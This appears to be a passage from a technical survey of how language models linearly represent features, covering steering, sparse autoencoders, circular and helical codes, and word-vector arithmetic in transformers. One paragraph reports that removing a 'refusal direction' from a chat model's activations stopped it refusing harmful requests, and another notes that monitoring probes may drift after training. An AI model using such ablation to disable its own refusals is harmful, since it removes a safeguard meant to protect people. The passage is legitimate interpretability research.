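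Steering experiments provide evidence that models use some of these directions. Alexander Turner and co-authors (2023) subtracted the internal vectors for one prompt from those for a contrasting one, such as "Hate" from "Love", and added the result while the model wrote. This shifted the sentiment of the text in models such as GPT-2 XL and also made text less toxic. Later, Arditi and co-authors found a direction r for refusal, the average difference between a chat model's vectors on requests it refuses and requests it answers. Adding r made the model refuse harmless requests. Removing the component along r, as Bolukbasi and colleagues did with the gender direction, stopped it from refusing harmful ones. Yao and colleagues point out that these two edits don't test quite the same thing. Adding r tests a particular displacement, so doubling r would double the edit. Removing the component along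 r depends only on the line through the origin that r lies on, so doubling r would change nothing. Both experiments can succeed without showing that refusal has a single well-defined vector.

In all these studies someone chose the feature beforehand. Sparse autoencoders look for features without labels, in much the same way as sparse coding found the senses of "bank". They compute strengths z from the internal vector h and rebuild h from them:

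z = ReLU(W_e h + b_e)

h ≈ W_d z + b_d

Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the sum of the strengths, so only a few are above zero for any one text. The columns of W_d are then candidate feature vectors. Huben and co-authors (2024) found interpretable ones in Pythia-70M, such as a feature for words beginning with "w". Templeton and co-authors (2024) applied the method to a middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and found many features, including ones for the Golden Gate Bridge, security vulnerabilities in code and sycophancy. When they increased the strength of the bridge feature, the model started talking about the bridge in its answers.

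Successful steering is good evidence for the particular features that researchers steered. The method can't show that features in general are linear, because it represents every vector as a sum of fixed directions whether or not the network works that way. Lee and colleagues make this criticism of much of the literature, which assumes linearity to justify linear tools. Researchers who don't try nonlinear alternatives can't know whether those would have worked better.

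### How stable the directions are

Recent studies mostly confirm that linear probes and steering work, but they also find that the directions depend on the layer and change with training. Agarwal and co-authors (2025) tested hallucination, persuasion, pessimism, refusal, sycophancy and truthfulness. Lee and colleagues report that both probes and steering worked best at the fifteenth layer of a 28-layer model, and studies of sentiment and political views also found the clearest results in the middle layers. However, the proofs that features should be linear, including the one by Park and colleagues, cover only the last layer before the unembedding. Lee and colleagues list this mismatch between theory and experiment as an open problem.

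Further training can change a feature's direction without making the feature harder to detect. Nabi compared the base version of Qwen3-0.6B with a version trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. Probes fitted separately to each model distinguished reasoning problems from factual questions perfectly, scoring 1 on the same 0-to-1 ranking scale as before. But the average cosine between the two models' probe directions was only 0.445. In 1,024 dimensions, many different probes can separate a few hundred examples, so the probes might differ even if the feature's direction had not changed. The difference between the two groups' average activations doesn't depend on the choice of probe, and its cosine between the models was about the same, 0.453. Nabi used a publicly released checkpoint rather than training one, so reinforcement learning may not have caused the whole change. Either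 way, a probe used to monitor a model may need refitting after further training.

Some directions turn out to have parts. Zhang and McCoy studied sentences of the form "the linguist will see the chef", with 77 occupations and 5 verbs. Because a plain sum of word vectors doesn't record who saw whom, they combined a vector for each word with a vector for its role in the sentence, using the tensor product f ⊗ r, which is the table of all products of a coordinate of f with a coordinate of r. A linear map can undo the combination. If u has a dot product of 1 with the subject's role vector and 0 with the other two, then

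(f₁ ⊗ r_subject + f₂ ⊗ r_verb + f₃ ⊗ r_object) u = f₁

which is the vector of the subject. Representations built this way, followed by a fitted linear map, explained over 60% of the variance in the vectors of Qwen3-8B, OLMo2-13B and GPT-OSS-20B at the full stop of the sentence. Probes that Zhang and McCoy calculated from the fitted formula performed comparably to ordinary trained ones. "The subject is a chef" can thus have a direction of its own without the model having to learn an unrelated direction for every pairing of word and role, as with the squares and discs in Othello. The sentences all had the same structure, however, which made it easy to say what the roles were.

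Park and colleagues found directions in Llama 2 7B for gender, plural and the relation between a country and its capital, but not for the relation between a thing and its parts. More generally, whether a direction can be found for a relation between words seems to depend on how often the words occur together.

### Circles

Josh Engels and co-authors found that GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week on one circle and the months of the year on another. They studied sums such as "two days from Monday" and found that the models used the circle in computing the answers.

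In an idealised version, day k lies at the angle θ = 360° × k/7, with Monday at zero, and the internal vector contains

cos(θ) u + sin(θ) v

where u and v are two directions of length one at right angles. Two linear projections recover the position on the circle, since the dot products with u and v give cos(θ) and sin(θ). These are:

| | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
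| Along u | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 0.62 |
| Along v | 0.00 | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.43 | −0.43 | −0.97 | −0.78 |

No single direction puts the days of the week in their proper sequence, let alone with Sunday next to Monday. Along u, Tuesday and Sunday have the same value, and so do Wednesday and Saturday. A direction 10° away from u gives all seven days different values, but in the order Monday, Tuesday, Sunday, Wednesday, Saturday, Thursday, Friday.

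For the same reason, no single steering vector can move every day two days ahead. The offset from Monday to Wednesday is (−1.22, 0.97), while the offset from Thursday to Saturday is (0.68, −1.41), which points almost the opposite way (cosine −0.90). Adding the first offset to Thursday gives (−2.12, 1.41), which is still closest in direction to Thursday. Moving two days ahead is a rotation by 103°, which is a linear map, so one matrix can do it for every day.

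A linear decoder can still detect whether the day is Wednesday. The dot product with Wednesday's position on the circle is 1 for Wednesday, 0.62 for Tuesday and Thursday, and lower for the other days, so a threshold of 0.8 picks out Wednesday. As in Othello, whether there is a direction depends on the choice of feature, since the yes-or-no feature "is Wednesday" has one although "day of the week" doesn't.

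This is also an advantage of bending a line. The model that stored a word's position as a single number t had no linear readout for "is third". If it stores (t, t²) instead, the readout

6t − t² − 8.5

gives 0.5 when t is 3, −0.5 when t is 2 or 4, and lower values everywhere else. The points now lie on a parabola, and a straight line can cut off any one of them.

Yao and colleagues say that the circle of weekdays doesn't have to contradict the linear representation hypothesis. A one-dimensional feature corresponds to a line through the origin and a two-dimensional one to a plane, and an invertible linear map takes lines to lines and planes to planes. The weekdays fit a version of the hypothesis that allows planes, but not one that says every feature is a single direction.

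### Helices and other curves

Numbers combine a line with several circles. Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark (2025) examined how GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B add two-digit numbers. They described the vector for a number a as a linear map of the list

a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T)

with a cosine and a sine for each of the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. With one period this is a helix, which goes round in a circle as it rises with a. With four it is a helix in nine dimensions.

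Each part encodes a different property of the number. The first coordinate is an ordinary linear feature for size. For T = 2, the cosine is 1 for even numbers and −1 for odd ones, so parity also has a direction. For T = 10, the numbers 7, 17, 27 and 37 all lie at (−0.31, −0.95), so the position gives the last digit. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the models use the helix to add numbers, roughly as one adds hours on a clock face. Turning by the angle for a and then by the angle for b ends at the angle for a + b.

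The list contains nine quantities that a linear decoder can read, so one can describe the helix within the linear framework. But the decomposition is informative only because someone worked out which functions of a to use. A researcher who probed only for a would have found the number's size but missed the circles.

Lei and Cooper (2025) report a similar curve in Llama 3 70B, where the chemical elements lie on a spiral. This fits the periodic table, in which properties repeat as elements get heavier. Such a curve is a manifold, a set of points that looks flat up close but bends over longer distances. A steering vector that works at one point on the curve can lead off it at another, as with the weekdays.

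### Codes by size

In the clearest counterexample, even a plane isn't enough to represent the feature. Róbert Csordás and co-authors (2024) trained recurrent networks with gated recurrent units (GRUs) to read a sequence of tokens and repeat it. The smallest networks stored the tokens at different positions by giving each position its own order of magnitude rather than its own direction. The authors call these onion representations because one has to peel them layer by layer.

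A single coordinate is enough to show how this works. Let each token be 1 or −1, and let the network store a sequence of three as

h = z₁ + 0.1z₂ + 0.01z₃

The sequence 1, −1, 1 is encoded as h = 1 − 0.1 + 0.01 = 0.91. Since h is positive, the first token is 1. Subtracting 1 leaves −0.09, so the second is −1. Adding 0.1 leaves 0.01, so the third is 1. Each sequence has its own value, so no information is lost.

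A linear decoder can read the first token from the sign of h, but it can't read the second. If we ignore the small third term, h is −1.1, −0.9, 0.9 or 1.1 when the second token is −1, 1, −1 or 1 respectively, so no single threshold on h separates the second token's two values. Yet h is an exact sum of features, each multiplied by a constant, so a vector can be a sum of features even when a linear decoder can't read all of them.

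It is unclear how much this result matters for transformers. The networks were small, the task was artificial, and larger GRUs did develop linear representations. This kind of code also needs high precision, because noise of 0.02 would be enough to make the third token unrecoverable. Still, the result shows that training can produce a representation that no choice of directions or planes will separate.

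### What the hypothesis now claims

The strong form of the hypothesis, that all features are directions, is false if the weekdays count as one feature. A looser form also allows planes and larger subspaces. The small GRUs are still counterexamples to it as a claim about neural networks in general, but it remains open for transformers.

The weak form, that some features are directions, has so much support that it is no longer very informative. Finding a direction for one feature is also little evidence that the next feature has one. Lee and colleagues compare two studies of "gender", one about turning "king" into "queen" and the other about stereotypes in sentences such as one where somebody asks a nurse a question. Evidence for a direction in the first case isn't evidence for one in the second. Each new model also has to be tested separately.

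Their survey therefore replaces both forms with a definition for a single feature. One first fixes a model M, a location l inside it, a feature f with the correct value y(x) for each input, and a distribution D of inputs. One also chooses a measure of error and a tolerance ε. If h(x) is the internal vector at l, the feature is linearly represented there when some matrix W and constant b satisfy

average over D of error(W h(x) + b, y(x)) ≤ ε

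This covers only whether the model forms a representation. The model also uses that representation if a specified change to h(x) produces the corresponding change in the output.

Under this definition, whether the claim is true of Othello-GPT depends on the values of f. Here D is random legal games, l is the fifth measured point, the error is the share of squares classified wrongly, and ε is 0.02. The claim is true if the values are mine, yours and empty, since linear probes were 99% accurate, but false if they are black, white and empty, at least for the probes that Nanda and colleagues trained, which were 75% accurate. Adding the vectors reduced errors from 2.72 to 0.10, which supports the separate claim about use.

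Because W and b have to work across the whole of D, fitting d + 1 arbitrary points is no longer enough. But the definition doesn't require the representation to come from training. With a tolerance of 2%, the untrained digit network that Alain and Bengio probed would contain a linear representation of the digits, and with a tolerance of 30%, ELMo would linearly represent Hewitt and Liang's random word tags.

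## Does word-vector arithmetic carry over to transformers?

Word-vector arithmetic partly carries over to transformers. Pairs of words that differ in the same way have partly parallel offsets in a transformer's token embeddings and in its unembedding, much as in word2vec. In the middle layers, arithmetic on the raw vectors gives the right capital city only about half the time. It works better after applying a matrix that extracts the relevant part of each vector. For some relations, neither an offset nor a matrix reproduces what the model does.

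The old analogy test excluded the question's own words as answers and favored words that were already close together. A high score could also reflect a difference between two classes of words rather than a relation between individual pairs. The newer experiments avoid only some of these faults.

### Token embeddings

Like word2vec's vectors, a transformer's token embeddings don't depend on context. The forum post *Mech Interp Puzzle 2* averaged the offsets between the embeddings of countries and their capitals, using only names that are single tokens. The average offset explained 18.58% of the variance for countries left out of the average, compared with 0.25% for a random vector.

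Real word2vec vectors also fall far short of 100%, although the post says they should come closer to it than the transformer does. If the post's figure is an average squared cosine, as its remarks on cosine similarity suggest, it is roughly comparable to the mean cosine of 0.198 that Fournier and colleagues measured between skip-gram offsets for encyclopaedic relations, which include capitals. The transformer's embeddings therefore look about as regular as word2vec's.

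The post measured offsets directly, so it didn't need to exclude any answers. But it used a random vector for comparison, which is a lenient baseline. In the skip-gram vectors, even offsets between mismatched pairs had a mean cosine of 0.170, so much of the 18.58% may only be due to countries and capitals lying in different regions.

The post also reports a direction for the number of characters in a token. One reader tested whether Pythia-70M uses this direction to place line breaks in fixed-width text, and found that removing or adding it made little difference. Another participant replied that in a different model, changing the direction had strongly affected line breaks after 80 characters.

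### Unembedding vectors

Unembedding vectors don't depend on context either. Park and colleagues looked for offsets between them in Llama 2 7B, using 27 concepts: 22 relations from BATS, four pairs of languages, and a contrast between common and rarer synonyms such as "bad" and "terrible". For each concept, they averaged the offsets of all word pairs except one and measured how far the remaining offset extended along this average. They repeated this for every pair and compared the results with those for 100,000 random word pairs. The real pairs lined up much better than the random ones for every concept except the relation between a thing and its parts.

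Leaving out the tested pair keeps it from influencing the average, and without a search for the nearest word, closeness alone can't produce a success. But few random pairs go from a country to a capital, so comparing against them wouldn't reveal whether Germany and Tokyo line up with the average offset as well as Germany and Berlin do.

An offset in the unembedding also gives a readout. Let h be the final vector and u the unembedding vector of a token. The difference between the logits of "queen" and "king" is

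h · u_queen − h · u_king = h · (u_queen − u_king)

If the offset is a positive multiple of a gender vector g, this difference is the same multiple of h · g, so g can be used to measure gender for every such pair. In a test of this prediction, the direction from French to Spanish separated passages from the French and Spanish Wikipedias, while the gender direction didn't.

Steering generally needs a different vector from g. Adding v to h changes the difference between the "queen" and "king" logits by v · (u_queen − u_king), so v must have a positive dot product with g to make the output more female. To avoid changing concepts that can vary independently of gender, such as language, v must also have a dot product of zero with their vectors. Suppose g = (1, 1) and the vector from English to French is l = (1, 0). Adding g would make the output more French as well as more female, because g · l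 = 1. Adding (0, 1) changes only gender, because its dot product with l is 0.

Park and colleagues calculate the steering vector as

v = C⁻¹g

where C is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors, which describes how their coordinates vary together across the vocabulary. For a vocabulary of four words, let "king" be −g − l, "queen" g − l, "roi" −g + l and "reine" g + l. Then C has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and its inverse has the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2). The result is v = (0, 1), as required. The calculation relies on gender and language being uncorrelated across the vocabulary, which is exactly true of these four words and at best approximately true of 32,000 real tokens.

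The same matrix defines what Park and colleagues call the causal inner product, which replaces the ordinary dot product x · y with

xᵀC⁻¹y

Under this inner product, g and l are at right angles, and g can serve as the shared offset, the readout and the steering vector, so the product unifies the three notions of linear representation. However, a family of inner products meets the theoretical conditions, and Park and colleagues say they have no principle for selecting this one.

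On the prompt "Long live the", adding increasing amounts of the gender vector changed the top prediction from "king" to "queen", and "king" eventually dropped out of the top five. The choice between "king" and "King" didn't change, as the theory predicts.

They also reported that most of the 27 concept vectors were nearly orthogonal under the causal inner product, while those for related concepts, such as different verb forms, were not. Lee and colleagues cite an objection by Golechha and Nandi (2024) that even random concepts are nearly orthogonal in high-dimensional spaces. Using the causal inner product amounts to first whitening the unembedding, which rescales the space so that the vectors vary equally in every direction. Later work found that whitening can itself make random vectors nearly orthogonal.

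The objection removes most of the support that orthogonality seemed to give. It doesn't affect the results on offsets and steering, because a random direction wouldn't line up with pairs left out of the average or turn "king" into "queen". *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) reports that a sparse autoencoder found no meaningful features in an unembedding matrix without whitening. This independently suggests that whitening is useful, but not that the causal interpretation is right.

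### A vector that turns countries into capitals

A transformer's computation in its middle layers sometimes resembles word-vector arithmetic. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) found this in GPT-2 Medium, in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*. They gave the model an example question and answer about the capital of France, asked for the capital of Poland, and used the logit lens to follow the prediction through the 24 layers. The top token was "Poland" for several layers, until the MLP in layer 19 added a vector to the residual stream that changed it to "Warsaw".

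To find out whether this vector meant "Warsaw" or "capital of", they inserted it into a run on an unrelated text, which repeated the words "table mug free China". They replaced the outputs of the last six MLPs with the vector, and "Beijing" became the top prediction. They repeated the test with other countries, and with vectors for capitalising a word and putting a verb in the past tense:

| Task | Correct answer became the top token |
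|---|---|
| Capitals | 21.3% |
| Capitalising | 53.5% |
| Past tense | 7.8% |

These percentages are low, but the test is harder than the analogy test because the answer competed with the whole vocabulary, including the word from the prompt. In about 37% of the capital questions, the vector had no real effect, and the country's own name typically remained the top prediction. The analogy test would have hidden this failure because it excludes that name from the possible answers.

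The correct capital's high starting rank still helped. The vector raised it from roughly tenth place to about third, using an average that gives high ranks more weight. But the vector came from a single prompt about Poland, so it must carry something that applies to other countries.

Subtracting the capitalising vector made the first letter lower-case, as expected of an offset. The method was less successful in GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, where capitalising worked well but the effects on capital cities and past tense were weak. Merullo and colleagues also found no sign of the mechanism in relations where several inputs share an answer, such as a person's nationality.

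The models also did not seem to need it when the answer was in the prompt. In BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, removing 24 MLPs reduced accuracy by 17% on a task where the model could copy the answer, and by 73% on a nearly identical task where it had to capitalise the answer first.

### When an offset isn't enough

An offset adds the same vector to every input, so everything that distinguishes one input from another stays in the result. To get from Miles Davis to "trumpet" and from Cat Stevens to "guitar", a model has to select what it knows about their instruments and ignore the rest. A matrix can do that. Hernandez, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, therefore approximated the model's computation for each relation as

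o ≈ βWs + b

Here s is the subject's vector at a middle layer, such as at the last token of "Miles Davis", and o is the final vector from which the model predicts the answer. W is the Jacobian of o with respect to s, averaged over eight examples. W tends to underestimate the size of changes in o, which Hernandez and colleagues attribute to layer normalisation, and the factor β corrects for this.

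They tested 47 relations on GPT-J. In almost half of them, the formula predicted the same next token as the model for more than 60% of subjects. A pure offset, o ≈ s + b, did much worse. The full formula also did much worse when they applied it to the subject's embedding instead of its middle-layer vector, which shows that the early layers add information the formula needs.

For some relations, none of the linear methods tested worked. None matched the model on more than 6% of questions about companies' chief executives, although the model could name 69 of them. This is direct evidence that a transformer can retrieve a fact in a way that no single affine map (a matrix plus a constant) reproduces.

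Where the formula works, it also shows how to edit the subject. If o′ is the final vector for Cat Stevens, the change

Δs = W⁻¹(o′ − o)

should make the model answer "guitar" for Miles Davis. Hernandez and colleagues used an approximate inverse of W that keeps only its strongest directions. For almost all relations, these edits succeeded more often than the formula predicted the model's answers. An approximation can therefore be too crude to reproduce an answer and still be good enough to change it.

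This test doesn't bar any answers, so the formula has to choose from the full vocabulary. But it counts only the first token of an answer, which can be uninformative. In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) point out that when they asked OLMo-3-7B where 91 people had studied, its answer began with "University" for 54 of them. A formula that always predicts "University" would score 59% without distinguishing one person from another. Relations with only a few possible answers, such as the gender of a name, are easy for a similar reason.

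### Which relations work

On OLMo-3-7B, the formula's prediction matched the model's 87.5% of the time for capitals, but only 7.5% of the time for the names of people's fathers. Rohweder and colleagues attribute the difference mostly to what the subject's vector already contains, rather than to some relations being inherently more linear than others.

To test this, they put each subject into the neutral prompt "{} is known for" and used averaged Jacobians to estimate which words the subject's vector made more likely. They checked how highly this method ranked the answer the model gives when asked about a particular relation. Although the method used no information about the relation, its rankings correlated at 0.74 with the formula's success across 28 relations. The prediction failed at the extremes. The formula did better than predicted on gender, because there are only two answers, and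 worse on fathers and chief executives, which have hundreds of possible answers. The success rates may be somewhat too high, because the researchers chose the layer and β using the same subjects they scored.

The training text offers a further clue. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, counted how often the subjects and objects of 24 relations occurred together in the text used to train OLMo models, and compared this with how often edits like the one to Miles Davis worked. The correlation was 0.82. Edits worked more than 90% of the time, on average, once the pairs in a relation had occurred together often enough:

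| Model | Average co-occurrences per pair |
|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | about 1,000 |
| GPT-J | about 2,000 |
| OLMo-1B | about 4,000 |

The study examined OLMo at eight points in training, from 41 billion to 2 trillion tokens. Whether a relation was linear depended on how often the two terms in each of its pairs had appeared together by then, so relations with very frequent pairs were already linear early on. The larger models needed fewer examples, but three models are too few to establish a pattern.

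Models' better knowledge of common facts doesn't seem to fully explain the link with frequency. The correlation with the model's accuracy was lower, at 0.74 for OLMo-7B, and accuracy can be high without a good affine map. For example, the model named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time, but edits succeeded only 44% of the time. Stars and their constellations had occurred together only about 21 times on average. So knowing a fact differs from representing it linearly, at least for this relation. This doesn't prove that frequency causes linearity, because nobody changed the training text to test it.

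This result fits well with that of Rohweder and colleagues, since a capital that often appears alongside its country is likely to be prominent in the country's vector. Co-occurrence also plays a role in word2vec, but there the regularity remains even when the paired words never appear together. The OLMo study counted only how often the paired words appeared together.

### Arithmetic inside a subspace

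Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, kept the offset but applied a matrix to the vectors first. Their experiment is the closest repetition of the 2013 analogy test inside a transformer. They ran Llama-2-7b on phrases such as "She travelled to Athens" and took the residual-stream vector at the last token as the word's vector. The prefix told the model what kind of word to expect. Without it, accuracy on currencies was much lower, perhaps because words such as "real" are ambiguous. They then calculated

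Athens − Greece + China

and checked whether the nearest vector was "Beijing". On the raw vectors, accuracy for capitals was 47% at best.

A raw vector also records how a word is spelled, how long it is and what it rhymes with. These properties differ between Athens and Beijing in ways that have nothing to do with being a capital, but the search for the nearest vector takes them into account. Suppose that the first coordinate identifies the country, the second is 1 for a capital and 0 for a country, and the third depends on spelling:

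| Word | Vector | After removing spelling |
|---|---|---|
| Greece | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Athens | (0, 1, 3) | (0, 1) |
| China | (2, 0, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Beijing | (2, 1, 0) | (2, 1) |

The sum is (2, 1, 3), which is 3 away from "Beijing" but only 2 from "Athens", so the answer is wrong. Without the third coordinate, the sum is (2, 1), which is exactly "Beijing", and the cosine between the two offsets rises from 0.32 to 1. Two offsets can therefore match perfectly in a subspace (the set of vectors built from a few chosen directions) even when they agree only modestly in the full space.

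In a real model, nobody knows in advance which directions to keep, so Feucht and colleagues took them from attention heads that copy words. Their earlier paper, *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025), had distinguished concept heads, which copy a word's meaning, from token heads, which copy its exact tokens. They moved the outputs of concept heads from a Spanish–Italian translation prompt into a Japanese–Chinese one. The model then translated the Spanish word into Chinese, which showed that the heads had carried the word's meaning but not the target language.

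To isolate what these heads copy, Feucht and colleagues added up the OV matrices of the 80 strongest concept heads:

L = Σ O_h V_h

Feucht and colleagues multiplied every word's vector by L, which they call a concept lens, and repeated the arithmetic. Accuracy reached 80% in the best case. For capitals, it matched the model's performance when prompted with five examples. They built a token lens in the same way from the 80 strongest token heads. On analogies such as "code is to coding as dance is to dancing", this lens raised accuracy from about 30% to about 80%, according to their project page.

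The choice of matrix matters. The sum of all the heads' OV matrices did worse than the better of the two lenses on 11 of the 14 tasks from the original word2vec test. The concept lens did well on tasks about meaning, such as capitals and family words, and the token lens did well on changes of spelling, such as "quick" to "quickly". Noun plurals worked with either lens, but plural verbs worked only with the token lens, perhaps because a verb's ending reflects agreement with its subject more than meaning.

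The 80 heads together cover all 4,096 dimensions, so the lenses don't strictly remove anything. But accuracy held up when the researchers kept only the 256 strongest directions of each lens, which means the information needed for these analogies fits into about a sixteenth of the stream's dimensions.

Some relations can't be represented by a single offset in any subspace. An offset that turned "possible" into "impossible" and also "impossible" into "possible" would have to equal its own negative, and only the zero vector does.

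The experiment avoids the best-known fault of the analogy test, excluding the question's own words from the possible answers. Here the search evidently allowed them, since wrong answers were often words from the question. The offset therefore had to move the result away from "China". The lenses also came from heads chosen for copying, not from a matrix fitted to the analogies, so they couldn't simply learn the answers.

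However, the search covered only words from the same task, which is far easier than searching a whole vocabulary. The result also can't show how much of the offset is specific to a country, because there was no comparison against mismatched pairs. If "Beijing" is the capital nearest to "China", a general shift from countries to capitals would be enough to find it.

Feucht and colleagues also did not put the calculated vectors back into the model to test whether it would use them. On the project page, they suggest that the later MLPs may work in the same subspace as the concept heads, and that the vector that turned "Poland" into "Warsaw" in GPT-2 Medium may be the same kind of offset as Athens − Greece. That would connect the two results, but it is speculation, and the experiments used different models.

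## Why would training make features linear?

Researchers have proposed four causes: the softmax at the output, the behaviour of gradient descent, the statistics of text, and the ease with which later layers can use linear features. Proofs exist for the first three, but only for models that are little more than tables of vectors. None covers the middle layers of a transformer, where probes and steering usually work best.

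### The same formula at the output

Skip-gram and a transformer turn vectors into probabilities in the same way:

Skip-gram: p(o | w) = exp(u_o · v_w) / Σ_k exp(u_k · v_w)

Transformer: p(y | x) = exp(u_y · h(x)) / Σ_k exp(u_k · h(x))

In the second formula, u_y is the unembedding vector of token y and h(x) is the final, normalised vector for the text x. Both formulas are log-bilinear, meaning the log probability is a dot product minus a term that is the same for every candidate. But skip-gram looks up v_w in a table with one entry per word, while a transformer computes h(x) from the whole text through dozens of layers.

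The log-odds of "queen" to "king" (the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities) are again h(x) · (u_queen − u_king), because the sum in the denominator cancels. Suppose u_queen − u_king is (0, 2). Adding (0, 0.5) to the final vector then raises the log-odds by 1, which makes "queen" about 2.7 times as likely relative to "king", for any text. Conversely, if the log-odds are 1 higher after one text than after another, the first text's final vector must be 0.5 higher in the second coordinate.

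This holds even for a transformer with random weights. But it only gives each pair of tokens its own direction, and doesn't make "queen" minus "king" parallel to "woman" minus "man". As with word2vec, the two offsets are equal only if both pairs have the same log-odds after every text. This condition fails in a book about chess, where "He sacrificed his" makes "queen" far more likely than "king" but doesn't make "woman" far more likely than "man".

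### What gradient descent adds

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) studies a simplified language in which every token stands for one combination of yes-or-no concepts. A context fixes some of the concepts and leaves the rest open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but not gender, so "king" and "queen" can both follow. The paper's model has one vector per context and one per token, with no layers, and training adjusts these vectors until the softmax of their dot products matches the next-token probabilities.

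Their first result resembles the equal-ratio argument for word vectors. Suppose that in every context that leaves gender open, the log-odds of female to male are the same for all pairs of tokens that differ only in gender. This is true, for instance, if all the concepts are independent. The offsets of these pairs are then parallel, but only after we project them onto the space spanned by the contexts that leave gender open.

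The projection removes most of what we want to explain. In the remaining contexts, the log-odds depend only on how common the two genders are. If they are equally common, the log-odds are always 0, so every projected offset is the zero vector and we learn nothing about gender from the theorem. Jiang and colleagues had to leave out the contexts that fix gender because some probabilities there are zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

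Their second result deals with these zeros. A softmax can't produce a probability of exactly zero, so gradient descent keeps pushing the logits further apart. In the simplest case there are two contexts, one that fixes only "female" and one that fixes only "male", with vectors f₁ and f₀. For a pair of tokens whose offset, female minus male, is Δ, the loss is

exp(−Δ · f₁) + exp(Δ · f₀)

Reducing this loss is a classification problem, since Δ must have a positive dot product with f₁ and a negative one with f₀. Earlier work showed that gradient descent on such a loss turns Δ towards the direction that separates the two contexts by the widest margin. That direction depends only on f₁ and f₀, which are the same for every pair of tokens, so all the offsets end up parallel.

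For example, let f₁ = (1, 2) and f₀ = (−1, 2). Suppose "queen" minus "king" starts at (0, 1) and "woman" minus "man" starts at (0, −1), so they point in opposite directions. If training takes very small steps, the offsets are about (1, 0.03) and (1, −0.03) when their first coordinates reach 1. The cosine between them has then risen from −1 to 0.998.

If training also adjusts the context vectors, and all the vectors start orthogonal and equal in length, the offsets also line up with f₁ − f₀. The same direction then distinguishes female from male tokens and female from male contexts. Training here makes the readout and steering vectors coincide under the ordinary inner product, whereas Park and colleagues needed a special one.

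The proof covers only contexts that fix a single concept. When Jiang and colleagues trained a three-concept model only on contexts that fixed two particular concepts, the offsets for one of them depended on the value of the other. In our example, "female minus male" would have one direction for royals and another for commoners. Training on a complete set of contexts removed this dependence. In simulations with complete sets, three to seven concepts, and random dependencies between the concepts, the average cosine between offsets for the same concept was between 0.97 and 1, so linear structure does not require log-odds matching. The structure also persisted when training used Adam and incomplete sets of contexts.

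The evidence from Llama 2 7B was weaker. Jiang and colleagues subtracted the final vectors of sentences in one language from those of their translations in another. As the theory predicts, the average difference between French and Spanish contexts aligned better with offsets between French and Spanish tokens than with offsets for unrelated concepts. But the cosine similarities were much lower than in the simulations. One likely reason is that all contexts share the same weights, so a transformer can't adjust each context's vector separately.

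### Which tokens can follow which contexts

Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, ask which table next-token training implicitly factorises, as Levy and Goldberg did for word2vec. Like Levy and Goldberg, they give every context its own freely adjustable vector. They argue that after long training, the directions of these vectors depend mainly on which tokens ever follow a context, and hardly on how often. The zeros are again the reason, because the logit of a token that never follows a context must fall without limit, while finite differences between logits are enough to get the other probabilities right.

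The table therefore has a 1 wherever a token follows a context at least once and a 0 everywhere else. Subtracting each context's average gives the table that training approximately factorises. Suppose there are four tokens and four contexts, and each context allows two of the tokens:

| | He became a | She became a | The palace belongs to the | The cottage belongs to the |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
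| queen | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| man | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| woman | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

Both "queen" minus "king" and "woman" minus "man" are (−1, 1, 0, 0). The table breaks down into two singular vectors, gender and royalty, each with a singular value of √2. Singular vectors are like eigenvectors, but they also work for tables whose rows and columns list different things. If the text contained six contexts about gender instead of two, gender's singular value would rise to √6. Zhao and Thrampoulidis show that, for a simplified squared-error loss, the time needed to learn a direction is inversely proportional to its singular value, so the model would learn gender about 1.7 times as fast as royalty.

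A small two-layer transformer learned in a similar order. It could tell animals from plants by the 20th pass through its training data, but learned finer classes, such as animals that live in water, only between the 40th and 200th.

The directions don't usually correspond to features people would name. In tables built from children's stories and Wikipedia text, with 1,000 tokens and 10,000 contexts, individual directions had no clear meaning. Recognisable groups such as months, numbers and past-tense verbs appeared only when Zhao and Thrampoulidis combined the signs along the strongest five to seven directions. Each group occupies a region with several flat boundaries. So next-token training could produce linear structure without producing a single direction for "past tense".

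They also found meaningful groups in GPT-2's vectors. But building the full table for its training text would have taken too much computing power, so they couldn't check whether the table predicts these groups. Their theory also assumes at least as many dimensions as tokens, whereas real language models have far fewer.

### Shapes in the statistics of text

In the attribute model of word vectors, parallel offsets follow from yes-or-no attributes that independently affect which words appear near a given word. Two papers from 2026 extend this approach to other kinds of attribute.

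Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, start from the observation that how often two months occur together depends mainly on the time between them. January and March, for instance, should be about as closely associated as June and August. Four seasons are enough to show why this produces a circle. Suppose that a season's association is 1 with itself, 0.3 with the seasons before and after it and −0.2 with the opposite one:

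| | spring | summer | autumn | winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| spring | 1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| summer | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| autumn | −0.2 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 |
| winter | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.3 | 1 |

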